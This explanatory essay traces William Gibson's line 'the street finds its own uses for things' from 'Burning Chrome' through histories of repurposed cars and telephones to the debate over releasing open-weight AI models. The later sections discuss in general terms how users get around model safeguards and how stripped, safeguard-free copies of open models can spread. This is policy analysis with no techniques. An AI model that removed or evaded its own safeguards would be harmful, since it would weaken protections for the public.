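# "The street finds its own uses for things": William Gibson's maxim and the debate over AI misuse and open release

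## Where does the line come from, and what did it mean?

"The street finds its own uses for things" is a line from "Burning Chrome", a short story by the American-Canadian science-fiction writer William Gibson that the magazine *Omni* published in July 1982. "The street", in Gibson's sense, means people who use a technology without the authority, training or approval of its makers. The line has become a proverb that people quote when a technology is used in ways its makers never planned, as when disc jockeys began to play the turntable as an instrument. The same idea now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence, especially over whether companies should release AI models that anyone can download and alter.

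In the story, the line comes from a man explaining why he took a drug that made him miserable. It is gloomier there than on its own, where it sounds like praise for ingenuity.

### Gibson and the cyberpunks

Gibson grew up in a small Virginia town, spent the late 1960s drifting around North America and Europe, and settled in Vancouver, where he began writing. He knew very little about computers. According to *The Prophet of Cyberspace*, an essay on his early career, he had never owned or used one when he wrote his first stories, which he typed on a mechanical typewriter from 1927. Much of the slang that readers took for futuristic was language he had picked up from drug dealers and bikers on his travels. His best-known sentence about technology was also originally about drugs.

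His stories made him the leading figure in a small circle of writers that included Bruce Sterling, Rudy Rucker, Lewis Shiner and John Shirley. Critics gave them several labels, and "cyberpunk" stuck. In *Mirrorshades*, the anthology that introduced the group to a wider public, Sterling (1986) placed their work where two formerly separate worlds overlapped: "the realm of high tech, and the modern pop underground". Older science fiction had admired scientists and giant public works such as the Hoover Dam. The cyberpunks wrote about technology that people carry or wear, like the Walkman and the soft contact lens, and about the hackers and petty criminals who got hold of it. Sterling also wrote that science was moving so fast that traditional institutions had "lost control of the pace of change".

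Cyberpunk fiction put a rather narrow range of people on its street. *Beyond Disability* (Tarapata, 2018), a study of bodies in Gibson's fiction, cites the editors James Patrick Kelly and John Kessel, who complained that no real future could consist of data thieves and megalomaniac managers. They pointed out that somebody would have to bake the bread and drive the trucks, and wrote, "Cyberspace needs electricians!" Most people who put a technology to unplanned use are not outlaws, though a reader who knows the maxim only from this fiction could easily think they are.

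### The sentence and the drug

Gibson first read "Burning Chrome" aloud in the autumn of 1981, at a science-fiction convention in Denver, to an audience of four that included Sterling. *Omni* printed the story the next summer, and it became the title story of a 1986 collection of Gibson's short fiction. The word "cyberspace" first appeared in this story.

The narrator is Automatic Jack, a hardware expert with a prosthetic arm. His partner, Bobby Quine, breaks into computer networks. Late in the story Jack recalls inhaling vasopressin, a hormone that doctors in his world give to old people who are losing their memory. Jack, who is neither old nor forgetful, wanted to relive a failed love affair, and the drug brought it back vividly enough to hurt him. The sentence in which he explains this begins with the drug's approved use, "to counter senile amnesia", and ends with the famous words.

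With that half restored, the line describes something quite modest. Jack has invented nothing. The drug strengthens his memory, as it would a patient's, but no doctor prescribed it and none would have accepted his reason for taking it. It doesn't free him from anything, and the person it harms is Jack himself. The speaker is also a character excusing his own behaviour, and his offhand remark doesn't amount to a theory of how technology spreads.

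Tarapata observes that the medical reference "usually eludes attention by scholars", although it establishes what "things" refers to. This oversight fits her argument that critics have neglected how Gibson writes about failing and altered bodies. Without the reference, "things" can mean any artefact, and the comparison between a supervised use and an unsupervised one is lost.

### The stolen program

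The plot uses the same idea, with higher stakes. Jack and Bobby are skilled but have never made a big score, and people say Bobby is losing his touch. Jack goes to New York to see the Finn, a dealer in second-hand and stolen goods, hoping to find something that will give them an edge. He comes away with a stolen program, which he later works out is a Russian military "icebreaker", software for cutting through the defences that guard computer systems and far more than a small-time thief needs.

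Bobby, meanwhile, has decided to rob Chrome, a crime boss with Mob connections who owns a brothel called the House of Blue Lights. The idea horrifies Jack, but he can see that the program makes it possible. After six weeks of preparation, they break in and empty her accounts. They give most of the money to charities, partly because there is too much of it to move and partly because Chrome could come after them if she had funds left. *Burning Chrome by William Gibson* (Kofmel, 2019), a reference entry on the collection, describes the outcome as the destruction of Chrome's power base "by redistributing her financial assets". Jack, the story's narrator, is harder on himself and concludes that they have in effect killed her.

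The icebreaker is an odd example of the street finding its own use for a thing, because its designers built it to break into protected systems and Jack and Bobby use it for that. As with the vasopressin, the function stays the same while the user changes. The theft gives a military capability to two people no army would have trusted with it. Even within the story, it is hard to say whether that turns out well. The victim is a criminal who profits from prostitution, and the charities get their money, but the theft leaves her as good as dead.

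In a subplot, the companies that supply Gibson's street are at least as reckless as the people on it. Rikki, whom Bobby treats as his lucky charm and Jack loves, wants artificial eyes like those of a media star. In a café Jack meets a boy who has just had a cheaper brand fitted, and he warns her that the boy's optic nerves may start to fail within six months. Several countries, including England and Denmark, have banned the implants. Rikki keeps saving for a pair, and Jack learns only after the break-in that she has been earning the money at the House of Blue Lights. The implants are dangerous even when people use them as the manufacturer intended, and the bans have not kept them from the boy in the café.

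### From a story to a maxim

The line was in use outside the story by 1986, when Sterling quoted it word for word in the *Mirrorshades* preface. He credited Gibson but did not name "Burning Chrome". He used the line to describe the "interzones" that fascinated the cyberpunks, and his examples came mostly from art and dissent: graffiti from the spray can, the subversive potential of the photocopier, and scratch music, whose inventors turned the phonograph into an instrument. These examples left out the medicine and pain of the original context, but Sterling did discuss drugs a paragraph earlier, where he pointed out that LSD came out of a laboratory at the drug company Sandoz and "ran through society like wildfire" once it escaped.

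Gibson himself then enlarged the claim. Gibson (1989), in *Rocket Radio*, an essay for *Rolling Stone* about the mass media and what he called "the Net", wrote: "The Street finds its own uses for things—uses the manufacturers never imagined." In 1982 he had set the street's use against the clinic's. Now he was setting it against the limits of what makers can foresee, which is a much bolder thing to assert. His examples differ more than the sentence suggests:

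| The thing | What the street did with it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Microcassette recorder, sold for executive dictation | Circulated banned political speeches in Poland and China | The speaker and the audience; it still recorded speech |
| Pager and cellular telephone | Served the trade in illegal drugs | The customer; they still kept people in touch |
| Aerosol can | Gave rise to urban graffiti | The surface and the purpose; it still sprayed |
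| Used chest X-rays | Became home-made records for Soviet rock musicians | The function itself |

Only the X-rays became a different kind of object. A pager works the same way for a drug dealer as for a surgeon, and its manufacturer could easily have foreseen that dealers would use it. "Never imagined" is too strong for at least some of Gibson's cases. The makers may not have cared, or may have had no say in who bought the product.

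A less often quoted passage in the essay describes makers who could not say what their invention was for. A BBC executive took Gibson round a small research laboratory in San Francisco that was working on interactive television, and nobody there could explain what he would be doing if he joined one of the projects. "They needed those verbs," he wrote. He drew a similar lesson from science fiction, which had predicted television for decades, usually as a means of personal communication, but had missed commercials and game shows. When people asked him whether the Net was a good thing, he replied that it was like asking whether being human was a good thing.

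A year later he applied the line to a form of AI. In *Cyberspace ’90*, an article for the trade magazine *Computerworld*, Gibson (1990) recalled the science fiction of his childhood, in which the public obediently used each new machine for its intended purpose. The street, he wrote, "persists in finding its own uses for things". His example was a report that Colombian cocaine barons were routing their shipments with expert systems, the commercial AI of the day, which applied rules drawn from human specialists. He cited only "reliable authority" for the report, so it is weak as evidence, but it shows that he counted a wealthy organisation with logistics staff as part of the street, as well as a boy with a spray can.

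Gibson was still not optimistic about popular control of technology. A 1993 Los Angeles Times profile, *William Gibson's Second Sight*, reports his belief that people no longer have any choice about how much technology they live with, because the market decides. That belief is broadly compatible with the maxim, since people can find their own uses for a technology even if they had no say in whether it reached them.

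Later admirers have tended to emphasize the line's hopeful side. In *Notes on the Cyberpunk Moment*, the media scholar Jenkins (2015) says it directs attention to a "bottom-up process of appropriation, remixing, hacking, making, and making do". But he also sees a problem with reading cyberpunk as inspiration. Students and colleagues at MIT kept telling him that they were trying to build something they had first met in a cyberpunk story, and he thought that the genre's ambivalence had been lost. He compares them to biologists who read *Frankenstein* and start reanimating corpses because it would be cool. Gibson had a similar worry about his own readers. *The Prophet of Cyberspace* recounts that he insisted his first novel, *Neuromancer* (1984), was about "what being hard and glossy does to you", while many young fans wanted to be hard and glossy.

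### Misquotation and misattribution

The published sentence has "finds" and "uses", but quotations of it vary. The most common variant has the singular "its own use for things", and it appears even in *The Prophet of Cyberspace*, which correctly traces the line to "Burning Chrome". Jenkins writes that the street "has its own uses for things", which loses the suggestion of search and accident in "finds".

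A more confusing error is crediting the line to *Neuromancer*. In a blog post, *faulty attributions*, the digital-culture scholar Rettberg described searching the novel's full text on Amazon and finding no sentence that combined "street", "use" or "uses", and "things", although web pages usually named the book as the source. The mistake is easy to make, since *Neuromancer* is far more famous than "Burning Chrome" and shares its world and some of its characters. Rettberg's readers suggested Gibson's second novel, *Count Zero*, and a later essay, "Academy Leader", but nobody in the thread mentioned "Burning Chrome". According to one commenter, a character in *Count Zero* remarks that the street "tries to find" its own uses for things. Gibson evidently liked the phrase and reused it, which helps to explain how it became separated from its original context, the vasopressin.

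### Terms for the argument about AI

The examples so far mix several kinds of use that the debate over AI needs to distinguish. *Repurposing*, which scholars also call appropriation, means using a technology for something its makers did not design it for, whether the result is good, bad or neither. The X-ray records are a clear example. *Misuse* means use that harms others or breaks the law, whether or not the makers foresaw it. The attack on Chrome is misuse but involves hardly any repurposing. The tapes of banned speeches were also misuse wherever the law forbade them, though few people outside those governments would have objected. Whether a use counts as misuse can therefore depend on whose law applies. Jack's inhaler fits neither term neatly, because the drug worked as designed and he hurt only himself.

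*Dual use* describes a technology rather than an act. A technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, or both civilian and military ones. The pager is dual-use, and so is any drug that acts on memory.

An *open-weight model* is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter, because its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) are public. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can monitor, restrict or withdraw its use. Jack's icebreaker resembles an open-weight model in that, once he has his own copy, the Russian military cannot see what he does with it or take it back.

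## Is it true that users decide what a technology is for?

Users have a real say in what a technology is for, but a smaller one than people often imply when they quote Gibson. The maxim, as people now use it, combines three claims:

- Makers fail to foresee important uses of their products.
- People without the makers' authority discover those uses.
- Makers cannot prevent them.

In 1982, Gibson wrote only that the street finds its own uses for things. In his 1989 essay, he added that makers fail to foresee those uses. He never wrote that makers are powerless, although his 1990 phrase "persists in finding" suggests it. Readers who quote the line to show that controlling a technology is futile are adding that claim themselves.

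Historians have studied two cases closely enough to test all three claims: the car on American farms and the household telephone.

### The car as a farm engine

The first American car makers sold cars as passenger vehicles, mostly to wealthy people in cities. Farmers hated them at first. Kline and Pinch (1996), in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, describe how country people called the car the "devil wagon" because it killed chickens and made horses bolt. In 1909 farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across several roads and trapped thirteen cars. The hostility faded as manufacturers introduced cheaper cars that could handle country roads, above all Ford's Model T, which appeared in late 1908.

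By then some farmers were using cars as engines. In 1903 George Schmidt, a Kansas farmer, told readers of the *Rural New Yorker* how to block up the rear axle so that the wheel could spin freely, then run a belt from the wheel to a corn sheller, saw or pump. Others powered butter churns and washing machines this way, and one rancher used a Cadillac to power his sheep shears. In 1915 a Maine farmer used his car for so many jobs that tax assessors could not decide whether it was a pleasure vehicle or agricultural machinery.

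When the *Rural New Yorker* asked seven manufacturers about the practice in 1906, six firmly opposed it, mainly because it could damage the engine or the differential, the gears that let the two driven wheels turn at different speeds. Raising only one wheel strained these gears, since that wheel spun while the other stood still. Ford was more receptive. A photograph from 1903, the year of Schmidt's letter, shows Henry Ford sawing wood with power from a new car, so at least one manufacturer saw this use about as early as the farmers did. His company's magazine later printed many stories about farmers who put the Model T to work, which suited the slogan "universal car".

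Other firms began selling products based on the farmers' idea. Kits for taking power from a car were on sale by 1912 and became common in 1917, when the war made farm labour and horses scarce. One kit cost $35 and drew power directly from the crankshaft, which avoided straining the differential. Kline and Pinch counted twenty-two companies selling kits that turned a car into a tractor, at prices from $97.50 to $350.

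Ford became less tolerant of alterations around the time it introduced its own truck and tractor. In 1916 it told dealers that they would lose their dealerships if they converted its cars into trucks, and in 1918 it warned that such alterations would void the owner's warranty. That same year a tractor makers' association asked the federal War Industries Board to ban the manufacture of tractor kits, though it is unclear whether the board agreed. Ford could discipline its dealers because they depended on it for their business, but it had much less control over farmers who used a jack and a belt to run machinery from their cars.

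Farmers kept using their cars for extra jobs despite disapproval, until small tractors, pickup trucks and rural electricity took over those jobs. Cheap federal loans in the 1930s helped farmers buy the equipment. One tractor kit was still on sale in 1940, aimed at farmers who owned an old car but could not afford a tractor. By the early 1950s, farmers had stopped using cars this way.

Kline and Pinch use this history to extend the theory of the social construction of technology. In this theory, an object has "interpretative flexibility" when different groups see it as different things, and "closure" comes when one meaning prevails. Earlier versions of the theory dealt mainly with the design stage. The farm car shows that users can reopen the question of what an object is for after engineers have settled its design, and that manufacturers can close it again by selling a separate product for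 each new use. For several decades farmers helped decide what a car was for, and their improvised uses helped create a market for the machines that later took over those jobs.

These users were also a fairly select group. Kline and Pinch found only one woman who had adapted a car herself, an independent farmer who pulled a hay rake with hers in 1918. Many farm men had already run steam or gasoline engines, and their neighbours expected men to be good with machinery. Users could also influence a technology without adapting it. In *User-made Immobilities*, a study of the American shift to cars, Kanger and Schot (2016) distinguish five roles for users, including making a technology seem legitimate and acting as citizens.

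### The telephone and "idle gossip"

Early telephone companies thought they were selling an improved telegraph, so they expected short, practical messages. Their customers were businesses, doctors, drugstores, and households that might order groceries. The companies complained about frivolous calls and told customers to be businesslike, according to *Telephone Use*, Lienhard's radio essay on the history of telephone advertising.

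People chatted on the telephone even though telephone companies objected. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* (2016), a telephone manager who surveyed calls in 1909 classed 30 percent of them as "idle gossip", lasting seven and a half minutes on average. The companies had a financial reason to object as well as a cultural one. Where customers paid a flat rate for local service, a long conversation tied up the line and earned nothing extra.

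The telephone industry was slow to promote social calls. A Californian company advertised the telephone in 1911 as a cure for the loneliness of farmers' wives, but most of the change came later. *Book Review* (Reed, 2000), which assesses the sociologist Claude Fischer's *America Calling* (1992), reports that managers marketed the telephone as a practical tool until the 1920s, when they realised that more Americans were buying cars than telephones. The Depression gave them another reason to change, as the share of households with a telephone fell from 42 percent in 1929 to 32 percent in 1940. By 1931 a Bell sales manual recommended regular calls to friends, on the grounds that letters alone would not sustain a friendship for long.

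The abstract of Fischer's *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité* (1990) attributes the telephone's social role to "the consumers alone", despite resistance from the industry. That is probably too strong. Fischer's *America Calling*, as Reed describes it, shows companies changing their advertising to win customers, and advertising a use helps to spread it.

Although the companies lost the argument over what callers could talk about, they had a good deal of success in shaping how callers talked. *Disciplining Telephone Users*, a conference paper on the years 1880 to 1920, describes how the companies used advertisements, printed instructions and corrections from operators to teach people to answer promptly, speak clearly and follow a standard script. The paper concludes that this training had largely succeeded by the 1920s, though many customers ignored the rules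 and some scholars take this as evidence of users' independence.

The telephone's history also fits poorly with the idea that makers lack foresight. Lienhard points out that Alexander Graham Bell, who patented the telephone, had predicted its social use. It was the managers who later sold it who thought of it in terms of the telegraph. Chatting was also an easy use to discover, since a device that can carry a voice to an order clerk can carry it to a sister. The public kept using the telephone to chat, and eventually gave the companies reason to think that social calls would be profitable.

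The hip-hop turntable is a better example of invention by users. In the 1970s, disc jockeys in the Bronx began moving records back and forth by hand under the needle, a technique called scratching. The turntable's makers adapted more quickly than the telephone companies. Technics introduced its SL-1200 turntable in 1972 for listening at home, and the 1979 version had a sliding speed control that suited disc jockeys.

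### Theories of unplanned use

The American philosopher Don Ihde (2008), in *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, argued against the belief that "a designer can design into a technology, its purposes and uses" (as quoted by McCormack, Wilson and colleagues, 2024, in *Mimetic Poet*). He called this belief the "designer fallacy", echoing the "intentional fallacy" of literary criticism, the mistake of treating an author's intention as settling what a text means. Ihde's argument concerns what designers can fix in advance, so it doesn't imply that they have no influence, just as the intentional fallacy doesn't imply that a text can mean anything.

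Researchers on appropriation study what happens after a product reaches its users. Baillette and Kimble (2008), in *The Concept of Appropriation as a Heuristic*, compare two traditions. British writers influenced by Marx used the word for a loss, as when managers take skills away from workers. French researchers usually use it for the more welcome process of bringing an unfamiliar object into everyday life. Some of them measure appropriation by the gap between how creators imagined a product would be used and how people actually used it. Others count any successful adoption, which would include an employee who learns to use office software exactly as its designers intended. Gibson's maxim is only about the gap, so evidence of appropriation in the broader sense does not by itself support it.

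The economist Eric von Hippel asked which users innovate. His "lead users" have a need months or years before most of the market does and expect to benefit greatly from a solution, so they build one themselves instead of waiting for a manufacturer. In a 1976 study of scientific instruments, he found that users had invented, built and first tested more than three-quarters of the significant improvements. Many of those users were scientists in well-equipped laboratories, not the sort of people Gibson's "street" suggests. The farmers fit the theory fairly well, since they needed small, cheap engines before manufacturers had much to offer them.

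Jonathan Zittrain, a legal scholar, shifted attention from the users to the technology. In *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008) he used the term *generativity* for a technology's capacity to produce unanticipated change through contributions from a broad, unfiltered public. His main examples were the personal computer and the Internet, but his five features also help to explain the farm car:

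| Feature | Meaning | The farm car |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | It makes difficult jobs easier | An engine saved hours of sawing or pumping by hand |
| Adaptability | It can serve many purposes | A belt on the wheel could drive many kinds of machine |
| Ease of mastery | People can learn to use and change it | Many farm men already understood engines |
| Accessibility | People can obtain it and learn about it | The Model T was cheap, and farm journals printed advice |
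| Transferability | One person's changes can easily reach others | Limited: each farmer needed a kit or had to build the device |

The biggest difference between software and the car is that a programmer can write something once and millions of people can run it, including people who could never have written it. Zittrain saw that a computer that runs any program its owner installs will also run a malicious one installed by mistake, and that the network that distributes useful software distributes viruses too. A farmer who attached a belt badly ruined his own differential, but a virus can damage thousands of other people's computers. Zittrain feared that frightened users would retreat to closed devices whose vendors decide what may run on them.

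### Designs that favour some users over others

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) that some technologies favour particular social arrangements, whoever uses them. One of his examples was a mechanical tomato harvester developed at the University of California, which cost more than $50,000 and made sense only on large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although output rose. Winner did not think anyone had plotted against small growers. He also discussed the atomic bomb, which in his view requires a strict chain of command because it is so deadly.

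Someone who puts more weight on users could reply that the harvester's effects depended on who owned the land and could borrow money, and that cooperatives of small growers might have shared the machines. This is a fair point about the harvester, but it also means that users need money and organisation before they can redirect an expensive machine. It does little to answer the example of the bomb. Winner's argument limits the maxim but does not refute it, because he did not hold that every technology is so rigid.

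Design can also narrow how people use ordinary things. In *Materializing Morality*, Verbeek writes that designers inscribe "scripts" in their products, meaning built-in prompts to behave in a certain way. A speed bump, for example, makes a driver slow down without any police officer present. Verbeek argues that this gives designers a specific moral responsibility. A script is seldom a complete barrier, since users can depart from it, as the farmers did. But makers can still change what most people do, because an awkward design or a voided warranty will put off many users who would otherwise have experimented.

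### Forgotten failures and powerful users

The famous examples are also a biased sample. People remember the scratched record because it became an art form, but nobody writes the history of improvised uses that were abandoned after a week. Even the celebrated farm car had its failures, as most of the tractor kits seem to have sold for only a short time. A 1929 survey of 538 prosperous Minnesota farms found cars on more than 90 percent of them, but Kline and Pinch report that it did not mention anyone using a car to run machinery. Two-thirds of those farms had a stationary engine, so they had little reason to improvise.

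According to a passage reproduced in LIRNEasia's *ICTs and loneliness* (2012), Americans made the telephone and the car into "technologies of sociability", but books and television developed differently. Von Hippel's figures do not remove the bias either, because they show who was responsible for successful improvements, not how many attempts by users failed. A few good cases can prove that important unplanned uses occur, but not how often they occur or how likely the next technology is to produce one.

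Powerful organisations also repurpose technology, often with more money and staff than anyone on the street. During a coal strike in 1919, a Detroit machine works reportedly powered its whole plant with two jacked-up Fords. In 2018 California police identified the suspect in the Golden State Killer murders with the help of GEDmatch, a website where amateur genealogists compared DNA to find relatives. American immigration authorities have bought location data that phone apps gathered for advertising. These organisations could count as part of the street in Gibson's sense, because they too acted without the makers' approval, and Gibson himself included cocaine barons. But the maxim would then no longer imply anything about ordinary people gaining power over institutions.

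The evidence supports a more qualified version of the maxim. When people can obtain, understand and alter a technology, some of them will use it in ways that its makers did not plan or did not want, and a few of those uses will matter a great deal. Makers sometimes foresee such uses but misjudge their importance. They can rarely eliminate a use once other people have the product, but they can make that use harder or sell something better. They keep more control where users depend on them for supplies, repairs or permission.

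## How is the maxim used in arguments about AI?

Writers who apply Gibson's line to AI mostly use it to welcome what amateurs make. It is hard to find anyone who applies it to harmful uses. But the idea behind it, that makers cannot foresee what people will do with their products, is central to the debate over misuse. Some people use that idea to argue that companies should release their models, and others to argue that they should wait.

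### Writers who quote the line

The fullest example comes from Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and digital-rights activist. In *AI and amateurism*, a June 2026 essay on his blog Pluralistic, he quotes the line alongside Gibson's remark that "cyberpunk was a warning, not a suggestion." He thinks the two belong together because cyberpunk writers loved new technology but were also terrified that it would be used for surveillance and control, and he says the early champions of the internet felt much the same.

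Doctorow likes the use of AI for "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and a model writes it. A journalist told him about making an app this way that shows an alert with the tail number whenever a plane flies over the journalist's house. Doctorow has no use for such an app, but he is delighted that somebody does. He compares vibe coding to older tools for non-programmers, such as HyperCard and Scratch, arguing that people can meet their own needs better than any technologist working on their behalf.

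He is much less friendly to the AI industry. He argues that companies promote vibe coding as a replacement for professional programmers because they have to promise investors enormous returns. The people who maintain free software, meanwhile, are receiving large amounts of insecure AI-written code. He expects the AI bubble to burst and local models, which run on a person's own computer, to outlast it. He thinks homemade software of this kind is how the street will find its own use for AI.

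The plane alert is a mild repurposing, because companies sell AI models for writing code and the journalist used one for that. The only thing the company could not have planned was the resulting program, so the case is closer to Zittrain's generativity than to the X-ray records. In his essay, Doctorow doesn't discuss attackers or say which models companies should release, so he takes no side in the debate over misuse.

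The technology blog Global Nerdy uses the line more casually, as the name of a category. The category includes *Notes from the “Becoming an Empowered AI Worker” session* (2023), which explains how to get ChatGPT to summarise articles and sort product reviews, along with posts about surreal AI-made beer advertisements. ChatGPT's makers would presumably have been happy with most of these uses.

The main arguments about releasing AI models don't depend on Gibson's words, although some of them rest on the same idea.

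### The argument for openness

One case for open-weight models starts from what users know. (Weights are a model's trained parameters.) It can be set out like this:

1. Users know things about their own needs that makers cannot find out.
2. Users therefore get better tools when they can alter the tools themselves.
3. To alter an AI model as much as they need to, users must have its weights.
4. The benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the harm that some people will do with them.
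5. So developers should release the weights.

On 24 July 2026 more than 200 companies and other organisations made a similar case in an open letter on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They wrote that open weights let organisations adapt a model to their needs, keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single provider. They also expected open weights to increase competition and lower prices. They asked policymakers to fund shared computing and datasets and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

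The users in the letter are mostly businesses and public institutions, rather than hobbyists like Doctorow's. The signatories did not promise to release anything themselves, and several sell hosted models. Cloud companies and chipmakers would benefit if more organisations ran their own models. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but "the street" is a poor description of the people making it.

The history of the farm car and von Hippel's research on lead users both support the claim that users know things makers don't. But only some users need a model's weights. The journalist could have made his plane alert with a hosted model. Weights matter more to a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company, or to a researcher who wants to retrain a model on a rare language. Having the weights also protects a business from losing a model it relies on if the provider withdraws it.

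The letter is weakest where it weighs benefits against harm. The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace. They reply that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that its developer missed. These are good reasons to give defenders access, but they don't show that a release helps defenders more than attackers. A bank's security team and a gang planning to rob the bank can download the same model on the same day, and the outcome depends partly on who can act on it faster.

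Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, disputes a different part of the case, that open AI spreads power more widely. In *Open Source*, an interview the AI Now Institute published five months before the letter, Whittaker (2026) said that companies had borrowed the good name of open-source software for something that works differently. She said that open-source software arguably did decentralise power. But even when a model's weights are published, building and running AI still takes huge amounts of data, labour and computing, and a few companies still control the distribution networks and set the technical standards.

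She grants that open models are useful because people can reuse them and run them without sending confidential data elsewhere. Signal itself uses a small open-source model to find faces in photographs so that people can blur them before posting, and the pictures never leave the phone.

Her objection therefore leaves the argument about users' needs mostly intact, but it damages the letter's larger claim that open weights will keep the gains of AI from concentrating in a few hands. A farmer could turn a Model T into a sawmill engine but could not build the next Model T. Similarly, people who download an AI model can adapt it but usually cannot build its successor. Open weights can still weaken a provider's hold over existing customers, who can move a model they already have to another cloud company.

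### The argument for caution

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar point about foresight in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In a passage quoted in Willison's *4 items tagged “jackclark”*, he wrote that GPT-4's makers did not know the range of its abilities, which people would "collectively discover in the coming years". He concluded that "we don't know the full extent of plausible misuses or harms".

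GPT-4 was a hosted model, so OpenAI could respond to whatever people discovered. The argument for caution asks what happens when a developer cannot:

1. Nobody can foresee all the harmful uses of a capable AI model.
2. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot recall them or make users keep the safeguards.
3. Some of the possible harms are serious enough to justify giving up the benefits of an earlier release.
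4. So developers should keep the weights of capable models private until they have good evidence that release is safe.

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an influential early version of this case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They accepted that openness had served software well, but argued that some AI models would soon be too dangerous to release in the same way. They suggested other ways to get many of the benefits, such as releasing a model in stages or giving outside researchers special access.

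A more recent version comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. Under their scheme:

- Most models could remain open.
- A model that exceeded a danger threshold but was valuable to science might go only to researchers with verified credentials, much as medical databases control access to genetic records. Others could experiment with it in a "sandbox", an isolated environment that never hands over the weights.
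- A model that could not be released safely at any tier would stay private.

They acknowledged in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they did not regard this as evidence of safety. More capable models might create dangers that earlier ones did not, and developers might discover those dangers only after release.

Unforeseeable harms make it hard to require evidence that a model is safe. A laboratory can test whether a model helps with known dangers, such as making a pathogen or breaking into a computer network, but not for a misuse nobody has thought of. If the standard required proof against every possible misuse, no developer could release anything. The tiers make sense only as a more modest policy of testing for the worst dangers that experts can name and accepting some risk from the rest.

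Releasing a model in stages reduces this problem a little. A developer that first offers a model as a hosted service can see how people use it before deciding whether to publish the weights. But the developer will not learn much about what people would do after retraining the model, since most hosted services restrict retraining or do not allow it.

The policy also depends on what other developers do. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic warned in 2025 that its hosted model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Chinese company DeepSeek had meanwhile released the weights of R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability. R1's higher score doesn't show that it was equally dangerous, because general ability is different from skill with weapons, but one company's restraint may still achieve little without common standards. The think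 tank therefore wants AI safety institutes in different countries to agree on tests and thresholds.

### The argument for defending elsewhere

The maxim can also suggest that trying to control AI models is a waste of effort:

1. Determined users will get round any safeguard on a model.
2. A safeguard that determined users can get round is not worth its cost.
3. Defences further downstream, such as spam filters, software repairs and checks on laboratory supplies, work whichever model an attacker uses.
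4. So effort should move from the models to those downstream defences.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defended a moderate version in their essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). They argued that a model often lacks the information needed to recognise misuse. A fraudulent email may read exactly like an honest one, and the harm may lie in a link that the model is never given. An email filter is better able to catch it. They concluded that defences against misuse should mainly be outside the model.

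*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts from the same problem, that an identical request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. It proposes checking the user. A classifier would assign the model's answer to a risk category, such as advanced virology, and the user would receive it only if their verified credentials, such as a post at a research institute, met that category's requirements. This could work for a hosted model, but people who had the weights on their own computers could run the model without the check.

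A leaky safeguard can still be useful because it makes misuse harder for most people. If 1,000 people want a model's help with a fraud and a safeguard stops 900 of them, it prevents nine-tenths of the frauds. Many of the other 100 will be skilled enough to have managed without AI, so the people it stops may be those whom the model would have helped most.

A partial safeguard can help even against a crime such as making a biological weapon, where a single success might be disastrous. If 1,000 people each independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, there would be about a 9.5 percent chance that at least one would succeed. If a safeguard stopped all but 100 of them, that chance would fall to about 1 percent. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because those who get past the safeguard are likely to be more capable than the rest. A 1 percent chance of a catastrophe may still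 be far too high, so nobody should rely on such a safeguard alone.

The sums also hold only if each person has to defeat the safeguard separately, which may not be true of an open-weight model. One expert can remove the safeguards and upload the altered version, and then everyone else only has to find and download it. People can also share ways around a hosted model's safeguards, but the provider can block these once it learns about them. The case for moving defences downstream is therefore stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

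Downstream defences can also fail, since determined people get past spam filters and buy laboratory supplies under false names. Anyone who rejects model safeguards for being imperfect would have to reject these defences too. Özcan and colleagues recommend several downstream measures, including closer oversight of laboratory equipment and teams that respond to AI-related incidents, but they insist that such preparation should "reinforce, not replace" the governance of AI itself.

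### Marginal risk

A person who misuses a model might have done the same harm without it. Marginal risk is the harm a released model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The maxim leaves this out because it is only about whether people will find uses for a thing.

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues put this idea at the centre of the debate with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed six steps for assessing a danger:

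1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how serious the risk is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence of the extra risk that open models create.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against that extra risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For fraudulent email, the assessment would begin by noting that criminals sent such messages long before AI could write them. The new risk would come from cheaper or more convincing messages that got past filters. When the researchers applied their framework to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped some steps and that existing research was not sufficient to measure the marginal risk of open models.

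American policy changed emphasis in a similar way. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that created the category of "dual-use foundation models". These were large, general-purpose models that posed, or that someone could easily modify to pose, a serious risk to security or public health. The definition applied even if the developer had added safeguards, which implied that users might get round them. Companies developing such models had to report on their training and safety tests.

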